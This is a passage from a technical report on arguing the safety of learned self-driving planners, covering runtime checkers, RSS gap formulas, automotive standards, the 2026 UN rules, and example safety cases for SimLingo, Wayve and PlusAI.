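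Running five networks costs about five times as much computation. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, instead measured the uncertainty within a single network, which scores 8,192 possible paths. They took a sample of these paths, sorted them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and added up the scores in each direction. Dividing by the total gives five shares p, and the uncertainty is

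H = −Σ p × ln p

H is 0 if all the points are in one direction and 0.69 if they are split evenly between two. Researchers found that the measure could identify situations in which the planner would fail. But a checkpoint that has firmly learned the wrong rule for fast vans may be quite certain, and so have a low H, when it turns in front of one.

How the system responds to a warning matters as much as the warning itself. In one test, Sima and colleagues replaced uncertain plans with the nearest of 20 standard paths that had scored well on average. The NAVSIM score for avoiding collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, but mostly because the car hardly moved. Progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2 and the PDM score from 90.3 to 64.2.

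Their own method adjusts the network's weights during the drive to reduce the uncertainty, and it scored 92.6. Adjusting the weights complicates the safety case, because the car's weights are no longer exactly the ones the developer tested.

### Many proposals and one choice

If a planner proposes several paths, a poor one does no harm unless the scorer selects it. But the scorer is usually a trained network too, so its choices can also vary with its training seed.

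Pei and colleagues measured what a bad choice costs. They copied the state of the simulator at a given moment, drove each proposed path for eight seconds from that state, and compared the chosen path with the best one. They tested three ways of choosing among the same proposals:

| Way of choosing | Picks the best path (%) | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained by imitation | 56.4 | 2.50 |
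| Fixed handwritten cost | 68.9 | 1.82 |
| Scorer trained on the likely results of each path | 86.6 | 0.62 |

Better proposals can make the driving worse. With the imitation scorer, an improved generator raised the score of the best proposed path from 90.33 to 91.36, but the score of the chosen path fell from 89.82 to 89.64. This happened with all five training seeds, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain it.

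A wrong choice of path also affects the driving that follows. In a further test, either the imitation scorer or the best scorer chose the path for the first four seconds, and then the same planner took over. Using the best scorer raised the result by 0.39 points when following a car on a straight road and by 2.04 points in unprotected turns.

The planner has a filter that discards paths leading off the road or into an imminent collision, but it can't account for a motorcycle that hasn't been detected. The filter accepted unsafe plans 2.70 per cent of the time overall and 5.14 per cent of the time at junctions with an obstructed view.

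### How a runtime checker works

In SafetyNet, the runtime checker tests each of the network's trajectories in three respects:

- Vehicle dynamics: acceleration, jerk and curvature must stay within limits that the engineers measured on a real car.
- Traffic rules: the car must stay on the drivable surface, give way, and stop at red lights and stop signs.
- Collisions: the planned positions must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and the distance and time to them must be sufficient.

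If the plan passes, the car follows it. If it fails, a simple program generates alternatives that follow the lane, such as holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. The checker tests these too, and the car follows the acceptable one closest to the network's plan.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* goes further and replaces the learned planner with complete textbook planners. These have no training seed, but they lack what the network learned from human driving.

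### A braking example

A well-known rule for distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of explicit driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. The car must be able to stop in time even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is

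d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, and ρ the response time. The rule pessimistically assumes that the car behind accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b₁, while the car in front brakes at b₂.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². (These values are invented.) Then

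d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 metres

If the network plans to follow at 20 metres, the checker rejects the plan and the fallback increases the gap. In the worst case, a car following at 20 metres would hit the car in front at about 24 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front if the other driver brakes no harder than b₂ and doesn't roll backwards. The car's own brakes also have to deliver b₁. If a wet road reduces b₁ to 3 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows to 36.4 metres.

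Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the gap a car must keep behind another when both are travelling at 90 km/h and the one in front can brake at up to 1 g, the acceleration of gravity. If the car behind can brake at 0.6 g or more, it needs 40.5 metres. If ice may reduce that to 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. Always keeping a gap of 695 metres would be impractical, so the checker needs information about when the road is icy.

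### What checkers have achieved in tests

Vitelli and colleagues used 80 hours of separate recordings to test the planner trained on 300 hours. They ran the test in a closed-loop simulation in which the other vehicles could brake for the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | Network with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
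| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The collision count includes coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road's edge, so it overstates actual crashes, but one event every 217 miles is still far too many for a safe car.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the time. That distance is too short to tell us much about the collision rate, because at the rate from the simulation, about half of all 150-mile drives would have no collision.

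A successor, *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), examines the checker's contribution more closely. It combines a learned planner, which already includes some post-processing, with a rule-based one. A shared checker rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds if other road users kept their current velocity. The program then scores the remaining plans and follows the best, or makes an emergency stop if none is left. The team switched off the planners' own safety checks and ran 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic.

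| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker | 40 | 38 |
| Rule-based planner with checker | 17 | 28 |
| Learned planner with checker | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with checker | 16 | 17 |

Combining two such different planners should provide more variety than combining two seeds. Still, the checker rejected both plans at once in 0.12 per cent of time steps, about 70 times as often as it would have if their failures had been independent, because some situations are hard for both.

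### Does a checker make training variance irrelevant?

Vitelli and colleagues nearly make this claim. They found that collisions were rare with the checker, however much data the planner had trained on, and concluded that the checker makes even immature planners safe to deploy. Those planners differed far more than two runs of the same training recipe with different seeds normally would. Similarly, in *Mosaic*, 15 to 17 collisions remained with the checker, whichever planner proposed the path.

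Both results concern the failures that the checker tests for. In *Mosaic*, the number of scenarios with a score of zero still ranged from 17 to 28. A scenario can also score zero because the car leaves the road or drives on the wrong side, and the checker tests for neither. The counts of 17 and 28 are small, so part of the difference may be chance.

A checker also doesn't necessarily remove the difference between two checkpoints. Roughly,

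accidents per mile = dangerous plans per mile × share the checker fails to stop

In SafetyNet's simulation that share was about 5 per cent. If checkpoint B proposes twice as many dangerous plans as checkpoint A and the checker misses 5 per cent of each, B still has twice as many accidents. The checker makes both accident rates 20 times lower, but the developer still has to find out whether the car runs A or B. The two would be equally safe only if the checker caught all the failures that vary from run to run.

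A checker can't catch hazards that the perception software misses. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a valet-parking system whose emergency brake depends on a learned object detector, so the brake never activates if the detector misses a pedestrian. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 collisions left in the full version of *Mosaic* to perception noise and the assumption of constant velocity, and most of the rest to faults in the benchmark. The checker's limits affect every planner that uses it, so training another seed would not help.

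The rules also cover only situations that someone anticipated. In one of SafetyNet's simulated failures, the car was close to the lane boundary when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The checker had no rule about how close the car could be to the boundary, and by then the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance.

Finally, the fallback may be dangerous. Suppose the car is halfway through the left turn when the checker rejects its plan. An emergency stop would leave it in the path of the van, whereas clearing the junction might have been safer. The emergency stop in *Mosaic* brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² and doesn't have to pass the checker. It stops a car travelling at 54 km/h in 14 metres, half the distance needed at 4 m/s², so a vehicle following closely may not be able to stop in time. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which also verifies plans before following them, likewise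 brakes as a last resort, without the assurance that a verified plan has.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which the car follows a new plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it prepared earlier, so it should never enter the junction without a safe way to finish. The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state and correctly calculates everywhere other road users could go. In practice, the calculation assumes they obey traffic rules.

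Frequent interventions can also make the driving worse. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) warns that a filter reacting separately at each step may not account for the planner's longer-term plan and can make the car overcautious. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate. Two checkpoints could have the same low collision rate even though one spends twice as long under the fallback's control.

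### Why a small component is easier to assure

Defenders of checkers can still argue that a few pages of explicit rules are much easier to assure than a network with millions of weights. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the RSS distance rules for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions. No comparable proof covers everything a large learned planner might do.

People can also find and correct mistakes in explicit rules by reading them. The original proof of the distance formula assumes that the car in front brakes harder than the car behind. Koopman and colleagues noticed that the formula can fail when the car behind has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the car in front starts braking at 4 m/s². The car behind holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the car behind needs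 less distance to stop. But the gap shrinks by 4 metres before the two speeds are equal, so the cars collide if they start less than 4 metres apart. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case, and the correction can be checked by hand.

The checker's rules also stay the same when the developer retrains the planner. A proof about the distance rule is as valid for the new checkpoint as for the old one, whereas the old checkpoint's test miles may be little evidence of the new one's safety. This is probably the strongest argument for a checker in a car whose planner changes every month.

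The proof covers the rule but not everything it depends on. SafetyNet's checker takes its forecasts of other road users from a separate prediction module, and RSS needs correct distances, speeds and braking limits. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry level road or icy hills, and proving the rule safe in each. The remaining uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognised its region. Developers still need measurements to answer that, but it is a narrower question than whether the whole planner is safe.

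A checker can also help with those measurements, because the developer can run each new checkpoint on the same recorded scenes and list the plans that the checker rejects. If B's plans fail at junctions where A's passed, the developer has found possible negative flips before any car drives with B.

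## How do standards and companies argue that a learned planner is safe?

Standards for automated driving mostly specify what a developer should analyse, test and record. They don't specify how large a gap a planner must leave before turning in front of a van, or how often it may misjudge that gap, so the developer has to argue that the result is safe. The developer can include a study of several training runs in that argument but doesn't have to.

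### Broken parts and poor decisions

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers failures of electronic systems. It would apply if a memory fault corrupted the planner's weights and the car turned into the path of a van. A planner can also cause that crash with every part working, because it learned a poor rule for judging gaps, and ISO 21448 covers such cases. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the subject of ISO 21448 as risks that come from limits in perception, decision-making or specification.

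ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to look for unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk in those it has found. Training several checkpoints and comparing their decisions can help with the search. If two checkpoints make different decisions about a cyclist who appears between queuing cars, the developer can add that situation to the ones it knows about. If all the checkpoints fail in the same way, the comparison doesn't reveal the failure, and the situation can stay unknown.

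ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles. According to Chen and colleagues' outline, it requires developers to identify hazards specific to AI behaviour, check the quality and coverage of their training and test data, and monitor the AI while it runs. Good coverage should also make checkpoints more alike. The outline has no separate item for differences between training runs, but it is only a few lines long, and the standard's individual clauses may address them.

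AMLAS is a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. In its six stages, the developer defines the component's role, sets its safety requirements, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. None of these stages is a comparison of training runs. A comparison would fit naturally in the training stage, where the developer has to justify how it arrived at the model. A developer who kept the best of several checkpoints should record that choice in the same stage. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for focusing on the period before release and relying on manual work.

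UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists topics the case must address but sets no pass mark for driving. The developer must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in use. For example, if a safety case assumes that the car forces an oncoming driver to brake hard in at most one in 1,000 left turns, the company has to count those events on the road. An indicator like this could reveal that retraining had made the planner worse, but only after the new checkpoint had gone into service.

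ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, deals with updates more directly. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a company that changes a released system has to assess the impact, run regression tests, verify and validate the system again, and update the safety case. Assessing the impact is the hard part with a learned planner, because retraining can change every weight. Engineers can often list the manoeuvres affected by changing one line of a hand-written program, but after retraining they can't rule out any manoeuvre in advance and have to rely on the tests.

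### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026) and set out a shared method for validating vehicles. They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

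The global rules for autonomous vehicles have two versions because countries regulate cars differently. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is legally binding and applies where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves whether and how to adopt it.

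Both require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, supported by simulation, closed-track tests and real-road driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

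A careful driver is a harder standard to meet than an average one. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used includes crashes caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If a careful driver's rate were half as high (an invented figure), the distance a car would need to drive without a death to show it was as safe would double, from 275 to 550 million miles. Road tests before release can't cover that distance, so the argument has to rely mostly on simulation, analysis and less serious events.

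The rules also bar a system from relying on real-time learning that modifies it while it drives, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This would probably exclude a method like Centaur, which adjusts the network's weights during the drive. A company can still retrain the planner on its own computers and send a new checkpoint to the cars.

UN Regulation No. 156 has applied to such updates since 2021. It requires a manufacturer to have a management system for software updates and to check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval. How this should work for automated driving is still under discussion. A list of remaining work from a spring 2026 session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds". Draft guidance on what evidence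 to provide was due at a September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

In a paper for a UN meeting on 26 and 27 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposes a lighter, lifecycle-based system that would avoid re-approval of model updates. This would save a lot of time for a company that retrains every month. But the seven updates in *ContinualDrive* mostly made the planners worse, and the usual measures often did not show it. Without re-approval, catching such an update would depend mainly on the manufacturer's own tests and on audits of its process.

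### Canada's position

Canada helped to sponsor the global technical regulation, but the duty to submit a safety case and the restriction on self-modifying systems will have no legal force there until the government puts the UN requirements into domestic law. Mondaq expects the government to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years. Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but those that also sell in Europe will have to meet both requirements anyway.

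China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's own national regulation would be based on the UN draft, but with additional and more detailed provisions.

### A safety case for SimLingo

Standards and regulations leave the safety argument to the developer, and few complete examples are public. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built part of such an argument for SimLingo, one of the CARLA planners that Bulat and colleagues tested. SimLingo is a vision-language-action (VLA) system, which takes camera images and written instructions and returns driving actions and a commentary in words. Accepting instructions creates a hazard that other planners don't have, because a passenger could tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

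Their method, RAISE, starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard procedure in the car industry. The analyst lists what the system should do and the situations it will meet, then works out what happens if a function fails in each situation. Yu and colleagues list five functions for SimLingo:

- process the camera information properly
- reach the destination
- comment on the driving situation
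- align its "action space"
- reject dangerous instructions

They combine these with nine situations, such as being at an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The analyst rates each hazardous event by how severe it is, how likely it is and how well people could control it. The most important events each get a safety goal.

Yu and colleagues add "safe events" to this procedure. These describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless. The safety case must cover them because a car that refused every instruction would never obey a dangerous one but would be useless. The researchers therefore wrote two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones, with blanks that a developer fills in for a particular system.

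The top claim in the resulting safety case is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. This claim covers only closed-loop driving in CARLA, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The argument then divides the claim by function and by situation until each part is small enough to support with evidence. For each lowest-level claim, the procedure searches the system's documentation for suitable evidence, but it sets no threshold for how strong that evidence has to be.

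Existing test results show why a threshold matters. In the CARLA tests by Bulat and colleagues, SimLingo never stopped for a blocked road or waited when a gap in traffic was too short. An assessor could challenge the top claim with these simulator results alone. But the results concern ordinary driving decisions, while the two new patterns concern only instructions.

Part of the reasoning also depends on the CARLA benchmark. Yu and colleagues say the car should accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without collecting too many penalty points. CARLA only halves a car's score for hitting a pedestrian, so avoiding penalties is a weak basis for a safety goal.

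The researchers leave several topics for later work, including ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, conflicting inputs and the handling of uncertainty. They also plan to make the method adapt as driving situations change. They do not mention repeated training, and they make their claim about SimLingo rather than a particular checkpoint. Because refusal is a yes-or-no decision, a small difference between checkpoints trained with different seeds could make one obey an instruction that the other refuses. A developer would have to retest refusals for every checkpoint.

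### 150 subcases for a Wayve planner

Chen and colleagues addressed the problem by looking at the development process. One of them works at Wayve, the British company whose AV2.0 system is their case study. AV2.0 uses a single neural network for all the driving tasks.

Assurance 2.0 is a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for writing safety cases. Its main addition is the defeater, a counterargument that the developer has to answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. Defeaters are meant to make developers look for reasons a claim might be false instead of only collecting support for it.

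The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace it with the more easily checked claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that these requirements are complete and correct. The side claim matters a great deal for a learned planner because nobody can write down a requirement for every combination of gap, speed and visibility at a left turn, and two checkpoints can meet every written requirement yet behave differently in a situation that no requirement covers.

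The framework then divides the case into three phases: requirements, testing, and the time after release. These contain five, six and four stages. Within each stage, the developer has to justify five factors borrowed from quality control in factories: people, machines, methods, materials and environment. "Materials" here includes datasets, requirements and test results. Each factor needs one subcase for the evidence and another for the quality of that evidence, which gives at least

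(5 + 6 + 4) × 5 × 2 = 150 subcases.

Chen and colleagues work out three parts of this structure for AV2.0:

| Part of the case | Evidence | Check on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements phase: materials | Written requirements for the operational design domain and for behaviour, analysis reports, change logs | Reviews, audits and a scoring report on the dataset |
| Testing phase: people | Résumés of the test managers, engineers and developers | A report that each person is suitably qualified and experienced |
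| After release: methods | Written procedures for monitoring, incident analysis, retesting and updates | Audits against ISO/TS 5083 and a cybersecurity standard |

None of this evidence measures how AV2.0 drives. Two checkpoints trained with different seeds would have the same requirements, testers and procedures, so nobody could use these three parts of the safety case to tell a good checkpoint from a bad one. The evidence is still useful, because an unqualified tester may miss a dangerous fault, and a company without an update procedure may load the wrong weights.

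Training also has no branch of its own. Chen and colleagues place component development inside the requirements phase. They list retraining protocols among the useful methods after release, but don't mention repeated training with different seeds. A developer could add such a study under "methods" or "materials", and would have to decide what the study should show.

The framework's checks on evidence are mostly qualitative, which Chen and colleagues say is insufficient for complex evidence. They plan to develop numerical measures of confidence and software that draws the argument diagrams from spreadsheets. Their worked tables contain claims and evidence but no defeaters, even though defeaters distinguish Assurance 2.0 from older methods.

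### What developers publish

Company documents usually give more detail about how safety work is organised than about its results. PlusAI develops driving software for trucks. PlusAI (2025) describes a safety case based on five groups of claims, which cover analysing hazards, designing for safety, testing, measuring performance, and managing releases. The tests include simulations, bench tests, and drives on closed courses and public roads. The company also says that it has replaced hand-written components with end-to-end AI models, and that its technology has driven more than five million miles in the United States, Europe and Asia.

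That mileage is hard to use as evidence that today's planner is safe. PlusAI doesn't say how many of the miles each version of the software drove, or how many crashes occurred. Even if the latest checkpoint had driven all five million miles without a death, the rule of three would only show a rate below 60 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 55 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers.

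NVIDIA supplies computers, simulators and driving software to other companies. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes end-to-end driving as a single model that takes in sensor data and produces the vehicle's path. A developer trains the model on one kind of computer, tests it in simulation on another and runs it in the car on a third. NVIDIA also recommends adding uncertainty estimates and guardrails to generative AI. The guardrails serve much the same purpose as a runtime checker.

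NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, which an American body has accredited for this work, checks whether partners' systems meet standards such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Outside inspection can make a safety case more credible, but if the standard doesn't require developers to measure how much checkpoints vary, a planner can pass without anyone having done so.

PlusAI (2026) announced that it was using NVIDIA's Alpamayo foundation model, a large pretrained network for driving, along with NVIDIA's safety technology. Starting from a shared pretrained model may make a developer's training runs more alike, but it can also give them all the same weakness. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may change a model outside the control of the company that uses it. The company's safety case then no longer describes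 the system in use. A truck developer can avoid this by keeping its own fixed copy of the weights and treating every new version from the supplier as a new training recipe.

Wayve's case study explains how the company could organise its evidence, but contains no road results or test scores. Neither the case study nor PlusAI's two announcements report how much a planner changes when the company retrains it. A company may well measure this internally, but developers can publish more, as Woven Planet's engineers did with their planner's simulated collision rates.

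### What is 93.4 per cent ready?

PlusAI publishes three figures every six months:

| Half-year | Safety case readiness (%) | Autonomous miles (%) | Trips without remote assistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 75 | 97 | 69 |
| First half of 2025 | 86 | 98 | 76 |
| Second half of 2025 | 90.1 | 99.2 | 79 |
| First half of 2026 | 93.4 | 99.8 | 85.2 |

The company plans to launch driverless trucks in 2027, once safety case readiness reaches 100 per cent and more than 90 per cent of trips need no remote assistance.

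PlusAI defines safety case readiness as progress toward completing the engineering evidence for safe commercial deployment. Its 2025 announcement called readiness a measure of how mature and complete the safety case framework is. The figure therefore describes how much of the work the company considers finished, not the probability that the truck is safe or the share of dangerous situations it can handle.

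PlusAI doesn't publish how it counts or weights the pieces of evidence in its safety case, so an outsider can't tell what is missing when the case is 93.4 per cent complete. If the case needed 1,000 equally weighted pieces, 66 would be missing. Those could all be maintenance manuals, or they could include the test of whether the truck stops for a pedestrian on an unlit road.

Software changes make PlusAI's readiness percentage harder to interpret. In the first half of 2026, the company released a version that added night driving and construction zones, along with what it called significant AI improvements. New weights and a larger operational design domain should make some of the old evidence out of date, yet readiness rose by 3.3 points. That could happen if the company repeated the affected tests or had already planned for the new version. PlusAI didn't explain in its announcement how retraining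 the network affects the percentage.

A score of 100 per cent would mean that PlusAI had completed its own list. An independent assessor could still find that the list omitted a hazard or that a test was too easy.

The other two figures measure how much the truck depends on people, and none of the three is a crash rate. At 99.8 per cent, a human controls about one mile in 500. At 85.2 per cent, about one trip in seven needs help. A truck that needs less help isn't always safer, because stopping to ask about a confusing road layout lowers the figure, while driving on and happening to get through does not. Under the definition announced in 2025, a trip counted only if neither a remote operator nor the safety driver on board intervened, but the 2026 definition mentions only the remote operator.

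### A safety case for one checkpoint

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. For a learned planner, that object should be a checkpoint rather than a training recipe. The left turn is again the example, and all the numbers are invented.

- Claim: checkpoint A, in the company's cars, causes at most one collision per million unprotected left turns at the mapped junctions of one district, in dry weather and daylight.
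- Simulation: in the simulator, A has at most one collision per two million turns. The evidence is 7.4 million simulated turns without a collision, in scenes that played no part in training or choosing A.
- Simulator accuracy: A collides at most twice as often on the road as in the simulator. The evidence is a comparison of close calls during 10,000 supervised turns on the road.
- Identity: every car runs the planner that the developer tested. The evidence is a digital fingerprint of the weights, which each car checks when it starts.
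- Side claim: the simulated test can expose a dangerous checkpoint. The evidence is a multi-seed study and a test of deliberately faulty checkpoints.

The number of simulated turns follows from the confidence that the developer wants. If the simulation claim and the accuracy claim each have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, both are right with at least 95 per cent confidence. For a clean record over n turns, 97.5 per cent confidence gives a limit of

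−ln(0.025) / n ≈ 3.7 / n

With n = 7.4 million, this is 0.5 collisions per million turns. Doubling it to allow for the simulator's errors gives the one per million in the claim.

For the accuracy claim, suppose the simulator predicts 25 close calls in 10,000 turns and the cars have 30. The true average could then be as high as about 43 at 97.5 per cent confidence, or 1.7 times the prediction. That is within the factor of two, provided that the simulator is at least as accurate for collisions as for close calls.

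The multi-seed study supports only the side claim. The developer trains four more checkpoints, B to E, and runs each through a million turns. B collides 40 times, always with cyclists who appear between queuing cars, and the other three have no collisions. The developer learns that the test contains this hazard and that the training recipe can produce a planner that fails to handle it. The next step is to test A on many variations of this situation, including some where the cyclist appears with less warning.

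The turns by the other checkpoints don't count toward the 7.4 million. Adding the three million collision-free turns by C, D and E would lower the apparent limit from 0.5 to 0.35 collisions per million turns without adding any information about how often A collides. If B had passed as well, the study would have shown little about the test, because the training recipe could be sound or the test could be unable to detect faults. The developer therefore also needs to test faulty checkpoints, such as one trained without any recordings of cyclists, because the test is too easy if that checkpoint passes too.

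An assessor could defeat the claim by arguing that the simulated drivers rescue the planner. Perhaps the oncoming car in the simulator always brakes in time when A pulls out, while some real drivers are looking at their phones. At the predicted rate, the 7.4 million turns include about 18,500 close calls. Suppose that braking by the other driver prevented a collision in a tenth of these, and that one real driver in 50 would not have braked. That would mean

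18,500 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 37 collisions

or five per million turns, five times the limit in the claim. The 10,000 supervised turns would almost certainly not reveal the problem, because they would contain only about 0.05 such collisions on average.

To answer this objection, the developer has to measure in recorded traffic how often drivers brake late or not at all, including drivers who had no reason to expect a car in their way. It then reruns the simulation with drivers who brake late or not at all as often as those in the recordings. If A still has no collisions, the objection fails. Otherwise, the developer has to improve the planner or withdraw the claim.

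The assessor could also object that the cars don't run the planner that the developer tested. Suppose the developer simulated A at full precision and then rounded its weights for the car's computer. The fingerprint only proves that all cars have the same rounded weights. Even if both versions made the same decision to go or wait in a test on 300,000 recorded approaches, by the rule of three they could still differ in one approach in 100,000. If one such difference in ten led to a collision, the rounding alone would add one collision per million turns, as much as the claim allows in total.

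A better answer is to repeat all 7.4 million turns with the rounded weights. The developer should also run the closest decisions on the car's computer, in closed loop, to catch errors from processing delays.

When the company loads a new checkpoint F, the fingerprint changes and the claim no longer applies. The measurements of late braking remain useful because they describe other drivers, but the developer has to repeat the simulated turns and compare F's close calls on the road with the simulator's predictions.
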